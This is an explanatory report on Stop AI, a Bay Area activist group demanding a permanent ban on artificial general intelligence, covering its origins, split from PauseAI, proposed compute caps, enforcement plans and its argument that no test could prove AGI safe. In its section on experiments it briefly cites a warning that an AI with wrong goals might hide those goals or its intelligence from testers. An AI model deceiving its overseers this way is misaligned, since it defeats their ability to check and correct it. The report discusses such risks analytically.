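# Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

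## What is Stop AI, and where did it come from?

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after breaking with PauseAI, a larger movement that wants to halt work on the most advanced AI until it is safe. Most of Stop AI's publicity has come from its blockades of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and from the criminal trial that followed.

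Most campaigners against advanced AI would let development resume if somebody showed that it was safe. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because its members believe that nobody could ever show this.

### AGI, superintelligence and two kinds of ban

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. Stop AI uses a slightly stricter definition. In its written proposal to governments, the group equates AGI with "smarter-than-human AI", meaning a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person in every domain. OpenAI has defined AGI both as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Stop AI (2025) quoted both definitions in a press release. The second is close to Stop AI's own.

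Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in every field. Stop AI thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of what researchers call recursive self-improvement. An AI that is better at AI research than the best human experts could design a better AI, which could in turn design an even better one. The group therefore wants the ban to begin at AGI. Its members have not always distinguished between the two in public. Kirchner named both when he stated the demand to a television reporter (Campbell, 2025, *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*), while a statement the group issued in November 2025 mentioned only superintelligence.

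A permanent ban has no condition under which governments would lift it. A conditional ban, or pause, ends if stated conditions are met, such as proof of safety or public consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, organised a prominent call for a conditional ban in October 2025. Its signatories, who included Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A conditional ban could last just as long as a permanent one if nobody ever met the condition, but supporters of the two disagree over whether any evidence should count as a reason to lift the ban.

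### Why some people expect extinction

People have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, usually while pursuing something else. Stop AI argues in its proposal that a system smarter than people might one day pursue a goal that does the same to them. Matthew Hall, who became the group's leader in 2025, made a similar comparison in KALW's local radio profile *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). He said that people wipe out ants that bother them without first trying to understand a conflict between two anthills.

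The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Morgan (2026) retells it in a long report on the San Francisco activists. Somebody instructs a powerful AGI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does so even where that means eliminating human beings. It acts without malice, but its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, and by the time they notice, they can no longer stop it. Others worry more about people misusing AI, for instance to start wars or spread disease.

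Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with Stop AI in its first year, gave a different argument for why AGI would lead to extinction. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen (2024) argued that AGI would consist of code and hardware, and that making and maintaining hardware requires extreme temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Components that got themselves copied more often would become more common, much as in biological evolution. Over a long enough time, the whole population of machines would drift toward meeting its own needs, whatever goals its designers had given it. Ellen put the long-run risk of extinction above 99%. One reader replied that only a fringe minority believes such a figure, even among people who worry about AI.

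Experts disagree widely about the odds that AI will cause human extinction, but the worry is not a fringe one. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all acknowledged that the extinction risk from AI was comparable to that from pandemics or nuclear war. Stop AI prefers a figure of 19%, which it draws from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. When an earlier press release gave a range of 14–30%, Ellen pointed out that a colleague had built it from two surveys with incompatible averages, and said that asking people to guess the probability of doom was a poor way to learn anything.

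### From "No AGI" to Stop AI

Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved to the Bay Area from Seattle, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Before he had an organisation, he campaigned against AGI under the name "No AGI", running social media accounts and organising protests in the winter of 2023–24. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes No AGI as an informal hashtag.

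On 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US protested together outside OpenAI's offices. They were protesting because OpenAI had deleted a line from its usage policy that prohibited military uses of its AI, and days later news came out that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. Dozens of people turned up as employees were leaving work and urged the company's engineers to quit.

The protest's two organisers already differed over whether a ban should be permanent or conditional, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Kirchner said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, wanted a global and indefinite pause "until it's safe".

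Kirchner told the press that evening that AGI should never be built, but his reasons differed from the ones Stop AI later put first. He said that if AGI did everything for everyone, people would lose their jobs and with them much of their sense of purpose, a concern that even a demonstrably safe AGI would not have addressed. He suggested that researchers instead pursue whole brain emulation (copying a human mind into a computer) to keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence". Stop AI's proposal uses almost the same phrase, but it mainly argues that no experiment could prove an AGI safe forever.

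Reichstadter, the other founder, is a jeweller by trade, with a degree in physics and mathematics and a long record of protest over other causes. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a mayor's offices in Miami. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He told Morgan that he had worried about powerful AI since college and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the worry concrete. He left two teenage children in Florida to join the campaign in California.

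Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI and, by Reichstadter's account, bonded over civil resistance. Their meeting led to Stop AI, which must have formed between the joint protest in February 2024 and that September, when the two were already blocking the road outside OpenAI.

### The break with PauseAI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name came from the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause two months earlier. It has since grown into an international network with local chapters. PauseAI US is a separate organisation within that movement, run from Berkeley by Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology.

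PauseAI has strict rules on protest. Under the code of conduct on its website, protesters must be nonviolent in word and deed, obey local, regional and national law, and cooperate with the police unless doing so endangers their own rights or safety. PauseAI counts property damage as violence. It also forbids tactics that many activists would consider ordinary protest, such as trespassing, barricading a gate or chaining oneself to a door.

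PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and within the law, and that it consults the authorities and any on-site security staff when planning protests. Organisers vet the signs and reject some, since even a picture of blood could look like a threat. One volunteer's job is to keep the crowd from blocking the sidewalk.

Kirchner and Reichstadter probably chafed at this. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Elmore told Goldman (2026) that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law. A few months earlier, her organisation had stated that Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let the two men take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors.

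Reichstadter says he and Kirchner both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow, so they set up a group that did. He does not describe this as an expulsion. Accounts differ on whether the two left or Elmore threw them out, and perhaps both happened, but they agree that the cause was the dispute over civil resistance.

The permanence of the ban probably played little part in the break. Nobody on either side has named it as a reason. In February 2024, Kirchner had stood next to Elmore and told the press that AGI should never exist, at a protest that, by PauseAI US's account, her group had mostly organised. She knew what No AGI stood for and worked with him regardless.

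Reichstadter's history is further evidence, because he was climbing bridges and going on hunger strike over climate and abortion rights two years before Stop AI existed. His willingness to use civil disobedience therefore cannot have come from his views on a permanent AI ban. Kirchner did not present the two demands as far apart. In a 2024 press release that WIRED later quoted, he argued that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that the same was true of "stopping AGI development altogether".

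An indirect influence is harder to rule out. Someone who expects a safe version of AGI to arrive one day has more reason to stay on decent terms with the companies that might build it than someone who wants those companies gone. But this is a conjecture about motives, and the accounts of 2024 do not support it. The difference over permanence does seem to have become part of Stop AI's identity later. In November 2025 the group ended a public statement with "We will NEVER pause."

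### The people and the numbers

Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She met Stop AI's founders at a protest in support of Palestine, began going to meetings and later joined the group's leadership council. In 2026, at age 69, she was sentenced to 14 days in jail for her part in the blockades, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report.

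Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined in June 2025. He had quit his job and lived on the street for a time, and he came to Stop AI while moving toward Catholicism, after a priest advised him to look for community. The members elected him leader that October. Derek Allen took part in the February 2025 blockade, and the group's July 2025 press release lists him as a third co-founder, though most accounts mention only two. Valerie Sizemore was one of five co-leaders in April 2026. Ellen, who made the argument about hardware, later became an adviser to the group.

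These people differ in outlook. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the root of the AI problem was "corporations running the world" and that for her the campaign was about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist. Hall describes it as part of a walk of faith. He told KALW that the members shared the aim of protecting humanity from superintelligence but did not agree on everything else, and that they argued a lot. Neither founder is still in the group. Stop AI has said that it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, though Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall the same year and then disappeared.

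Stop AI has always been a very small group. The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (February 2025) gives the only firm count: four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. The full-time members shared a house. When Hall moved in that summer, he joined three core members, none of whom had a day job. The group had no big donor. Even Techdirt's hostile *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes a loose body of volunteers without the philanthropic money that supports much of the work on AI risk.

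Stop AI's protests drew more people than the group had members, but not many more. The online event page for its *Next Protest At OpenAI*, a demonstration that had taken place by June 2025, lists 40 attendees. The page for another protest, which Hall hosted for Stop AI, lists 42. These figures come from online registration, so actual turnout may have been somewhat larger or smaller. A documentary about the activists reached a larger audience. The podcaster John Sherman released it in December 2024, and it had about 60,000 views before he took it down.

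## What would the permanent ban forbid, and could it last?

Stop AI's fullest account of its demands is the Stop AI Proposal, a short document it wrote in August 2024 and revised in February 2025. In its press releases, the group asks for a ban on AGI, but the proposal's seven demands cover much more, including AI models that people already use every day.

### The demands

Stop AI first wants governments to make AI companies shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy the ones that exist and never build another. It counts a model as general-purpose if its abilities match or exceed those of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The ban would therefore cover models that few people would call AGI. The group chose GPT-4 as the threshold because it could do tasks in many fields without being specifically programmed for them. Stop AI argues that such a model could in principle learn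 to do AI research, and that this could quickly lead to superintelligence, which the group expects to kill everyone.

Destroying the existing models would be hard because some developers have published them. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. A company can delete the copies on its own servers, but anyone can in principle run a model whose weights have been published, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) note in *The Price of Progress*. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which appears in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research group Epoch AI of the models that took the most computing power to train. Epoch AI does not count the model's variants separately, but governments would have to find every copy of each one. Stop AI also wants to ban developers from publishing the weights of large models, which would prevent new releases but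 would not recall the copies people already have.

The group would disband any company that exists only to build general-purpose AI, and any division that builds it within a larger company. It wants governments to track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and to cut off any company that tries to build a general-purpose model.

Stop AI also wants to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely, and to destroy all such content "everywhere", because of harms that AI already causes. It says that people can no longer trust what they see online, that scammers use the tools, and that others use them to make sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Fake messages from politicians could mislead voters. Developers also train their models on the work of writers, actors and artists without regard for copyright. Read literally, this ban would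 cover a phone's predictive text and the synthetic voices that read aloud to blind people. It would also be very hard to carry out, because officials would have to recognise AI-generated content to destroy it, and Stop AI itself expects that telling AI-generated scams from the real thing will eventually be impossible.

Stop AI would also let each profession vote on how AI is used in its work. If most people in a field voted against using an AI tool for some purpose, to keep their jobs, the law would ban that use. This is one of the few bans in the proposal that could be reversed, since the profession could presumably vote again. The group also wants to ban AI in mass surveillance and censorship, and in any field where biased training data makes it do more harm than good, such as insurance, where a system might wrongly deny claims because of a person's race or age. It asks governments to ensure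 that AI never infringes on the rights to vote, assemble and speak freely.

Finally, Stop AI asks them to listen to the public, citing 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI takes these polls as evidence that most people want AI development to stop. They are weaker evidence than it suggests, because someone can want slower progress, or no superintelligence, without wanting to destroy every model as good as GPT-4.

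Stop AI writes in its proposal that it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." The ban on generated content is hard to reconcile with this, since most of the reasons for it have nothing to do with survival.

### Who would enforce the ban?

Stop AI wants the United States to create a federal agency whose only job is to protect Americans from AI. Its members could not benefit from AI's development and would need enough expertise to understand new work without a company explaining it to them. The group complains that companies release systems faster than officials can make sense of them, so governments rely on companies to report on themselves. These requirements are fairly ordinary, since plenty of existing regulators have rules against conflicts of interest and hire technical experts.

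Unusually, members of the agency "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". The control problem is how to keep an AI that is more capable than people reliably within limits that people set. Stop AI calls this belief the most important requirement and says that members without it would fail to take the steps needed to ban AGI permanently.

The rule would make it very hard for the agency to review the ban. Suppose mathematicians published an apparent proof that a certain kind of AGI would always stay within its limits. Any staff member who found it convincing would no longer qualify for the job, so an official who was even partly persuaded would have good reason to hide it. The agency would give Congress the same advice whether or not the proof was sound. Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to find technical advice elsewhere, and the proposal would have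 closed the companies that employ many of the other experts.

Stop AI has some reason to worry about who staffs such an agency. People who hope to build a safe AGI one day might look for excuses to relax the rules. But Congress could deal with this by giving the agency no power to relax them. Officials often enforce laws they disagree with, and one who thought the control problem was very hard rather than impossible could still count chips and shut down illegal data centres. The belief test probably adds little to enforcement and makes it harder to notice if the ban rests on a mistake. Stop AI would presumably reply that there is no mistake to notice, because it holds that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever.

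### Two limits on computing power

The agency would need a way to tell which models are illegal. Regulators can't test whether a model is as good as GPT-4 until somebody has built it, but they can estimate its training compute beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a legal limit on it is called a compute cap. Stop AI proposes two caps, one far lower than the other.

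The higher cap is 10²⁵ operations. "As a start", Stop AI wants governments to destroy any neural network that took more than this to train. GPT-4 was the first model trained at roughly this scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which counted over 30 such models by 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to pick out models for extra regulation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the cap. It also found that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

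Stop AI admits that this cap "will eventually become obsolete", because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. It suggests governments would have to lower the cap or switch to another measure, such as the number of weights in a model. To prepare for this, it proposes a lower cap of 10¹² operations for anything that uses a neural network. It would phase out existing systems above this limit, slowly enough to keep infrastructure from collapsing. But it adds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction", so it would rather move too fast than too slowly.

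The group says that 10¹² operations is "similar in power" to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which it puts at 80 teraFLOPS. This is a mistake. Watson's figure is a speed: 80 trillion operations per second. The cap is a total, like the distance a car may travel, and a total cannot be similar to a speed. (Even if both were speeds, Watson's would be 80 times higher.)

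If the cap applies to total operations, a modern AI chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would use it up in a thousandth of a second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each example a network sees. A network with 100,000 weights could go through a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits about 28 times before reaching the cap. That is enough for it to learn to recognise digits, a common exercise for students, but little else.

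AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom in 2012, would have far exceeded this cap, even though it could only sort photographs into categories. Its creators trained it for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, each with a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or half a million times the cap. Stop AI says that the lower cap would leave room for "some innovation" in tools for particular domains, but a cap on total operations would rule out almost every such tool in use today.

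If the cap is a speed, it would be much looser. A computer doing 10¹² operations per second would do about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year, enough to train AlexNet about 60 times. At Watson's speed, it would do 2.5 × 10²¹. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares a run of 10²⁷ operations to training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a million times. So GPT-2 must have taken about 10²¹, which a machine as fast as Watson could do in five months. Reaching GPT-4's 10²⁵ at 10¹² operations per second would take over 300,000 years, but a speed limit does not help much unless it also covers people who link many machines together.

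Stop AI's wording supports the stricter reading, since it refers to networks "trained using more than this amount of compute". But the comparison with Watson and the talk of innovation suggest that whoever wrote it meant something looser. A government that wanted to adopt the proposal would have to ask the group which it meant, because the two readings differ by a factor of about 30 million over a year.

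In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes separate hard caps on the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. The training cap is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap is meant to keep it from working too fast. He would back up these legal limits with security features built into AI chips. He also proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with lighter rules for safer systems.

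A cap on running models would cover a source of progress that Stop AI's proposal leaves out. Until GPT-5, each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last in its main training phase. Transformer reports that OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. Developers now get much of their progress from further training after that phase and from letting models reason for longer when they answer. Training compute still matters, but it has become a worse guide to what a model can do.

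### How long would a cap last?

Stop AI expects algorithmic progress to make the higher cap obsolete. As Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes, better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same abilities with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

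If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would fit under the lower cap of 10¹² in about 29 years. That is a reduction by a factor of 10¹³, or about 43 halvings.

Others have found similar rates. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, which means a halving every seven and a half months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the gain at fourfold, or a halving every six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists both alongside the eight-month figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models rather than training them, and Amodei was guessing.

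A newer estimate is much faster. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race toward superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on a broad index of AI ability, then measured how quickly the compute needed for each score fell after a model first reached it. The compute halved every 2 months by a weighted average, and every 2.9 months by the median. The paper's forecast for the next year was a 20-fold improvement, with a lot of uncertainty. At that rate, the lower cap would last 10 years.

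| Estimate | Time to halve | Until Grok 4's abilities take under 10²⁵ | Until GPT-4's abilities take under 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 6.6 years | 50 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 3.8 years | 29 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 2.4 years | 18 years |
| MIRI, median | 2.9 months | 1.4 years | 10 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 11 months | 7 years |

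One commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's article objected that the fast result depends on two or three models. The commenter argued that the companies behind Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and Grok 4 used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Others could then match those models with far less, which makes progress look faster than it is among the most efficient developers. The objection seems right about the frontier of research. But a regulator would care about how soon somebody else could reach a known ability with little compute, and why the first model needed so much matters little for that. If Grok 4 was inefficient, developers could match its abilities under the higher cap sooner than the eight-month rate implies.

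The figures for the lower cap are much less believable than those for the higher one, because no trend is likely to continue through 43 halvings. By the rule of thumb above, 10¹² operations would be enough to train a network with 400,000 weights once on about 400,000 words, roughly the length of four novels. GPT-4 contains a good deal of knowledge about law, medicine and programming in many languages, and nobody could fit all of that into so small a network from so little text. Better algorithms alone could probably never produce a model with abilities as broad as GPT-4's using under 10¹² operations, let alone within 29 years. The higher cap has no such protection, and the table suggests that it would need lowering at least every few years.

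A ban might also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* examined whether the most important advances only help at large scale, which would make them harder to discover under a cap. The researchers tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, about a tenth of the original, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to do as well without each one. Some advances clearly do not depend on scale. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, already sped up training on the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Researchers could go on finding such advances under the higher cap, but they would struggle to find any under the lower one, because training that small version of GPT-2 would use up the whole compute allowance after about a thousand words.

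The lower cap would last longer, but it would be far harder to enforce. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take over a thousand leading AI chips running at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many. Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make such hardware. Stop AI's plan to track chips like nuclear supplies could work for the same reason. But an ordinary phone can do 10¹² operations in about a second. To enforce a total that low, governments would have to know what people were running on their own phones and laptops, and it is hard to see how they could do this without the kind of mass surveillance that Stop AI opposes elsewhere in the proposal.

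### Could any ban last forever?

Some of the best-known supporters of a ban think it could not last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's companion website, opens with the answer "No." Given enough time, they argue, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. Studying today's models might help people understand them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to learn enough to make AI much more efficient before they learn enough to make it safe.

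Yudkowsky and Soares think that a ban should not last forever. They guess that a permanent one would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would consider it a poor choice even if it did not, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to become what they wish and to explore the stars. They would use the time during a ban to make people smarter. Biotechnology is advancing, and within some decades it might produce researchers far more capable than anyone alive, who would have a chance of building a superintelligence safely on the first try.

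A calculation supports their doubts about enforcement. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody evades the ban and builds an AGI. The ban would then have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise the chance of lasting a century to 90%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 37%. For a ban to have a real chance of lasting forever, the yearly risk would have to keep shrinking toward zero, but better algorithms and cheaper chips push it up.

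Stop AI has already conceded part of this by calling its higher cap temporary. It could add that a law can be permanent even if enforcement is imperfect, as with laws against murder. But this comparison does not help Stop AI much, because society survives each murder, whereas Stop AI believes that a single AGI could end the human race.

A better reply is that permanence could make a ban work better while it lasts. If companies expected to resume in ten years, they would have reason to keep their researchers and chips and lobby for an early end. Investors who knew that AGI would never be legal might put their money elsewhere, and researchers would move to other work. Even if the ban failed after 40 years, the world would have had 40 years without AGI that it might not have had otherwise. This is plausible but untested, and a long ban that could be lifted only if a demanding condition were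 met might deter investors nearly as much.

If a ban is likely to fail eventually, it matters a lot whether people use those 40 years to prepare. Stop AI's proposal contains no plan for this. It funds no research into controlling AI, which the group regards as futile, and it does not mention making people smarter. Stop AI could accept human enhancement without contradicting itself, since it wants human thought to stay ahead of machines. But Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people so that those people can build a superintelligence safely, which Stop AI's ban would forbid.

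Aguirre's position is close to theirs. He calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable", but writes that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Stop AI's belief test would probably keep all three men out of the agency, although each wants governments to stop companies from building the systems Stop AI fears most.

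### China and Russia

A ban in one country would not be enough, since an AGI built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Stop AI plans to win a ban in the United States first, through the mass protest it hopes to build there, and then turn to China and Russia. It says it is starting with the United States because all the companies leading the race are American, which was close to true when the group wrote it. Over half of the large models that Epoch AI knows of come from the United States, but about a quarter come from China, and China's share has been growing.

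Stop AI says it has "faith" that people in China and Russia will want what it wants, because they too would not want to die or live under an AI dictatorship. If their governments refused to listen, the group says it would help their citizens resist peacefully, and that its members should be prepared to die doing so. It asked readers to help it find contacts in both countries. It also cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans agreed that the country should limit how powerful AI models can become, even if American companies risked falling behind China.

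This is the weakest part of the plan. Both governments restrict protest far more tightly than the United States does, and Stop AI does not explain how a movement of a few dozen people in California would help a protest succeed there. It also does not explain how countries would check on one another, or what would happen if the United States adopted a ban before China did. Chinese companies could then carry on and hire the researchers whom American companies had let go. Stop AI admits that it might fail, but says that it has to try.

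Yudkowsky and Soares would begin with an agreement between governments. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page for a planned march in Washington, calls for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. A treaty gives each government a reason to hold back, because the others have promised to do the same and agreed to verification. Stop AI seems to have moved in this direction. By February 2026 its aim was a permanent and binding international ban, according to Morgan, though the group had not published a plan for negotiating or verifying one.

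### From AGI to superintelligence

The group has also changed what it says the ban should cover. In the proposal, it asks for a permanent ban on AGI and mentions superintelligence mainly as what AGI could turn into. Kirchner named both to Campbell in May 2025, but the group mentioned only AGI in its July press release and only superintelligence in its November statement. Three months later, Morgan again gave the goal as a ban on both. Superintelligence has become more prominent over time, but Stop AI does not seem to have dropped AGI from its demands.

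Part of the reason may be that the argument always fitted superintelligence better than AGI. In the July press release, Stop AI wrote that nobody could have experimental evidence that a system "smarter than all of humanity" would stay safe forever, and concluded that governments should ban AGI. But by the group's own definition, an AGI only has to be smarter than any one person. The polls it cites also asked Americans about preventing superintelligence or "superhuman capabilities", rather than AGI. This reasoning supports a ban on AGI only if, as Stop AI also claims, an AGI could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence.

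Politics may also have played a part. Superintelligence had become the usual target for other campaigners by late 2025, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban it permanently, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). After Hall became leader, Stop AI's organisers talked less about extinction alone and more about job losses, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the resources that AI uses. Kaufmyn told Morgan that they did not want the message to be "all doom". Most of these concerns apply to AI well below the level of AGI, even though the group's wording was shifting toward more powerful systems.

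Whether the ban names AGI or superintelligence might change the law less than it seems to. Nobody can measure whether a model is superintelligent before building it, and Stop AI says that once it is built, it would be too late. A government that banned only superintelligence would still need a limit it could check in advance, such as a compute cap, set low enough to leave a margin for error. If officials believed that AGI could become superintelligence within months, they would have to set the limit below AGI, as Stop AI wanted.

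## Why does Stop AI say no safety evidence could ever be enough?

Stop AI argues that AGI should be permanently banned because, however long researchers tested it, they would only know that it had been safe so far.

### The argument in the group's own documents

In its proposal, Stop AI moves directly from the lack of experimental evidence to the conclusion: "so we should never build it." In its July 2025 press release, Stop AI adds that human extinction is irrecoverable, and that the people developing AGI therefore bear "the burden of proof regarding absolute safety". Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

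1. An AGI would have to stay safe forever, because a single failure could kill everyone.
2. Every experiment ends after a finite time.
3. So no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever.
4. Nobody could undo human extinction.
5. So nobody should ever build an AGI, whatever benefits it might bring.

Some people hope that an AGI would cure cancer or fix climate change. Stop AI replies that building one for that purpose makes no sense without proof that it will stay safe forever.

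The claim about experiments is correct. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what it takes for anything to last forever, illustrates the problem with a game. A player watches a long series of turns, some of them deadly, and chooses which ones to play. Every odd-numbered turn seems to be safe, but odd multiples of 999 are deadly. Somebody who has survived every odd turn up to 997 dies on turn 999, and nothing in the earlier turns would have revealed the exception. An AGI could likewise behave well for decades, until it met a situation in which its goals led it to kill people.

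A finite record can still be evidence against a high risk. Suppose an AGI has the same unknown chance of causing a disaster each year. If that chance were 10%, it would get through 30 years without a disaster only 4% of the time, so a clean 30-year record makes a risk that high unlikely. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year with similar confidence would take about 3,000 years. No record, however long, could rule out every risk above zero. Testing many copies at once would help only if they failed independently, but copies of one AI have the same weights and so probably the same flaws.

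Researchers also have to run their tests where a failure would not kill everyone, so they would be watching a system that could not take over and guessing how it would act if it could. In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom warns that an AI with the wrong goals might hide those goals, or hide how intelligent it was. He adds that experiments increasingly suggest today's systems are starting to develop the awareness of their situation that they would need to do this.

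In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen also argued that experiments cannot help because no AGI exists yet to test. This reason is weaker, because it applies to the first example of any technology and would disappear as soon as somebody built an AGI. He added that mathematics cannot take the place of experiments, because nobody can accurately model how a machine that modifies itself will affect the world around it. If he is right about the mathematics, Stop AI has a much stronger case, but that claim is about AGI in particular, and the limits of experiments do not establish it.

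### The missing premises

To conclude from the lack of proof that nobody should ever build an AGI, Stop AI must also assume that no risk of extinction is acceptable, however small. The phrase "absolute safety" comes close to stating this assumption, but neither document defends it. Suppose researchers somehow showed that a certain AGI had at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ever killing everyone. They would not have shown that it was absolutely safe, so by Stop AI's reasoning nobody should build it, even though plenty of people would accept that risk for a cure for cancer.

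Ellen might accept it too. In his version, nobody should build an AGI without a sound way to show that it will never kill everyone, or at least a guarantee that the long-term risk is below "some reasonably tiny % threshold". He does not expect anyone to manage this. But somebody could in principle meet the threshold, so his precautionary argument supports a very strict conditional ban. He needs his further claims about control to justify a permanent one.

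Stop AI has sometimes also assumed that the danger would not fade with time. In an October 2024 press release, the group said that AGI was more than 99% likely to cause extinction because nobody could prove that an AGI would not eventually want something deadly. Ellen called this "a reasoning leap". Nobody can prove that there will be no nuclear war next year, but that does not make one 99% likely. The group probably reasoned that any risk becomes a near certainty if people run it for long enough, which is true of some risks but not all.

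### How a yearly risk adds up

Suppose an AGI has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone. People then have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years (0.999^1,000). A ban with a 0.1% yearly risk of failure would have the same chance of lasting that long. People's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005%, and their chance of surviving forever is zero. Eubanks shows that anything with a constant yearly risk of destruction, such as a civilisation or the data on a hard drive, has a zero chance of lasting forever.

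Now suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% in the first century and then halves every century. If the first century's danger counts as 1, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. The whole infinite future is therefore only as dangerous as 200 years at the starting rate, so the chance of surviving forever is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

Eubanks gives a formula for a risk that falls a little every year instead of dropping once a century. If *p* is the chance of surviving the first year and the risk is multiplied by *b* each year, the chance of surviving forever is *p* to the power 1/(1 − *b*). He calls this exponent the "years at risk". For a risk that starts at 0.1% a year and halves over each century, *b* is about 0.993 and the exponent is about 145, so the chance of surviving forever is 87%.

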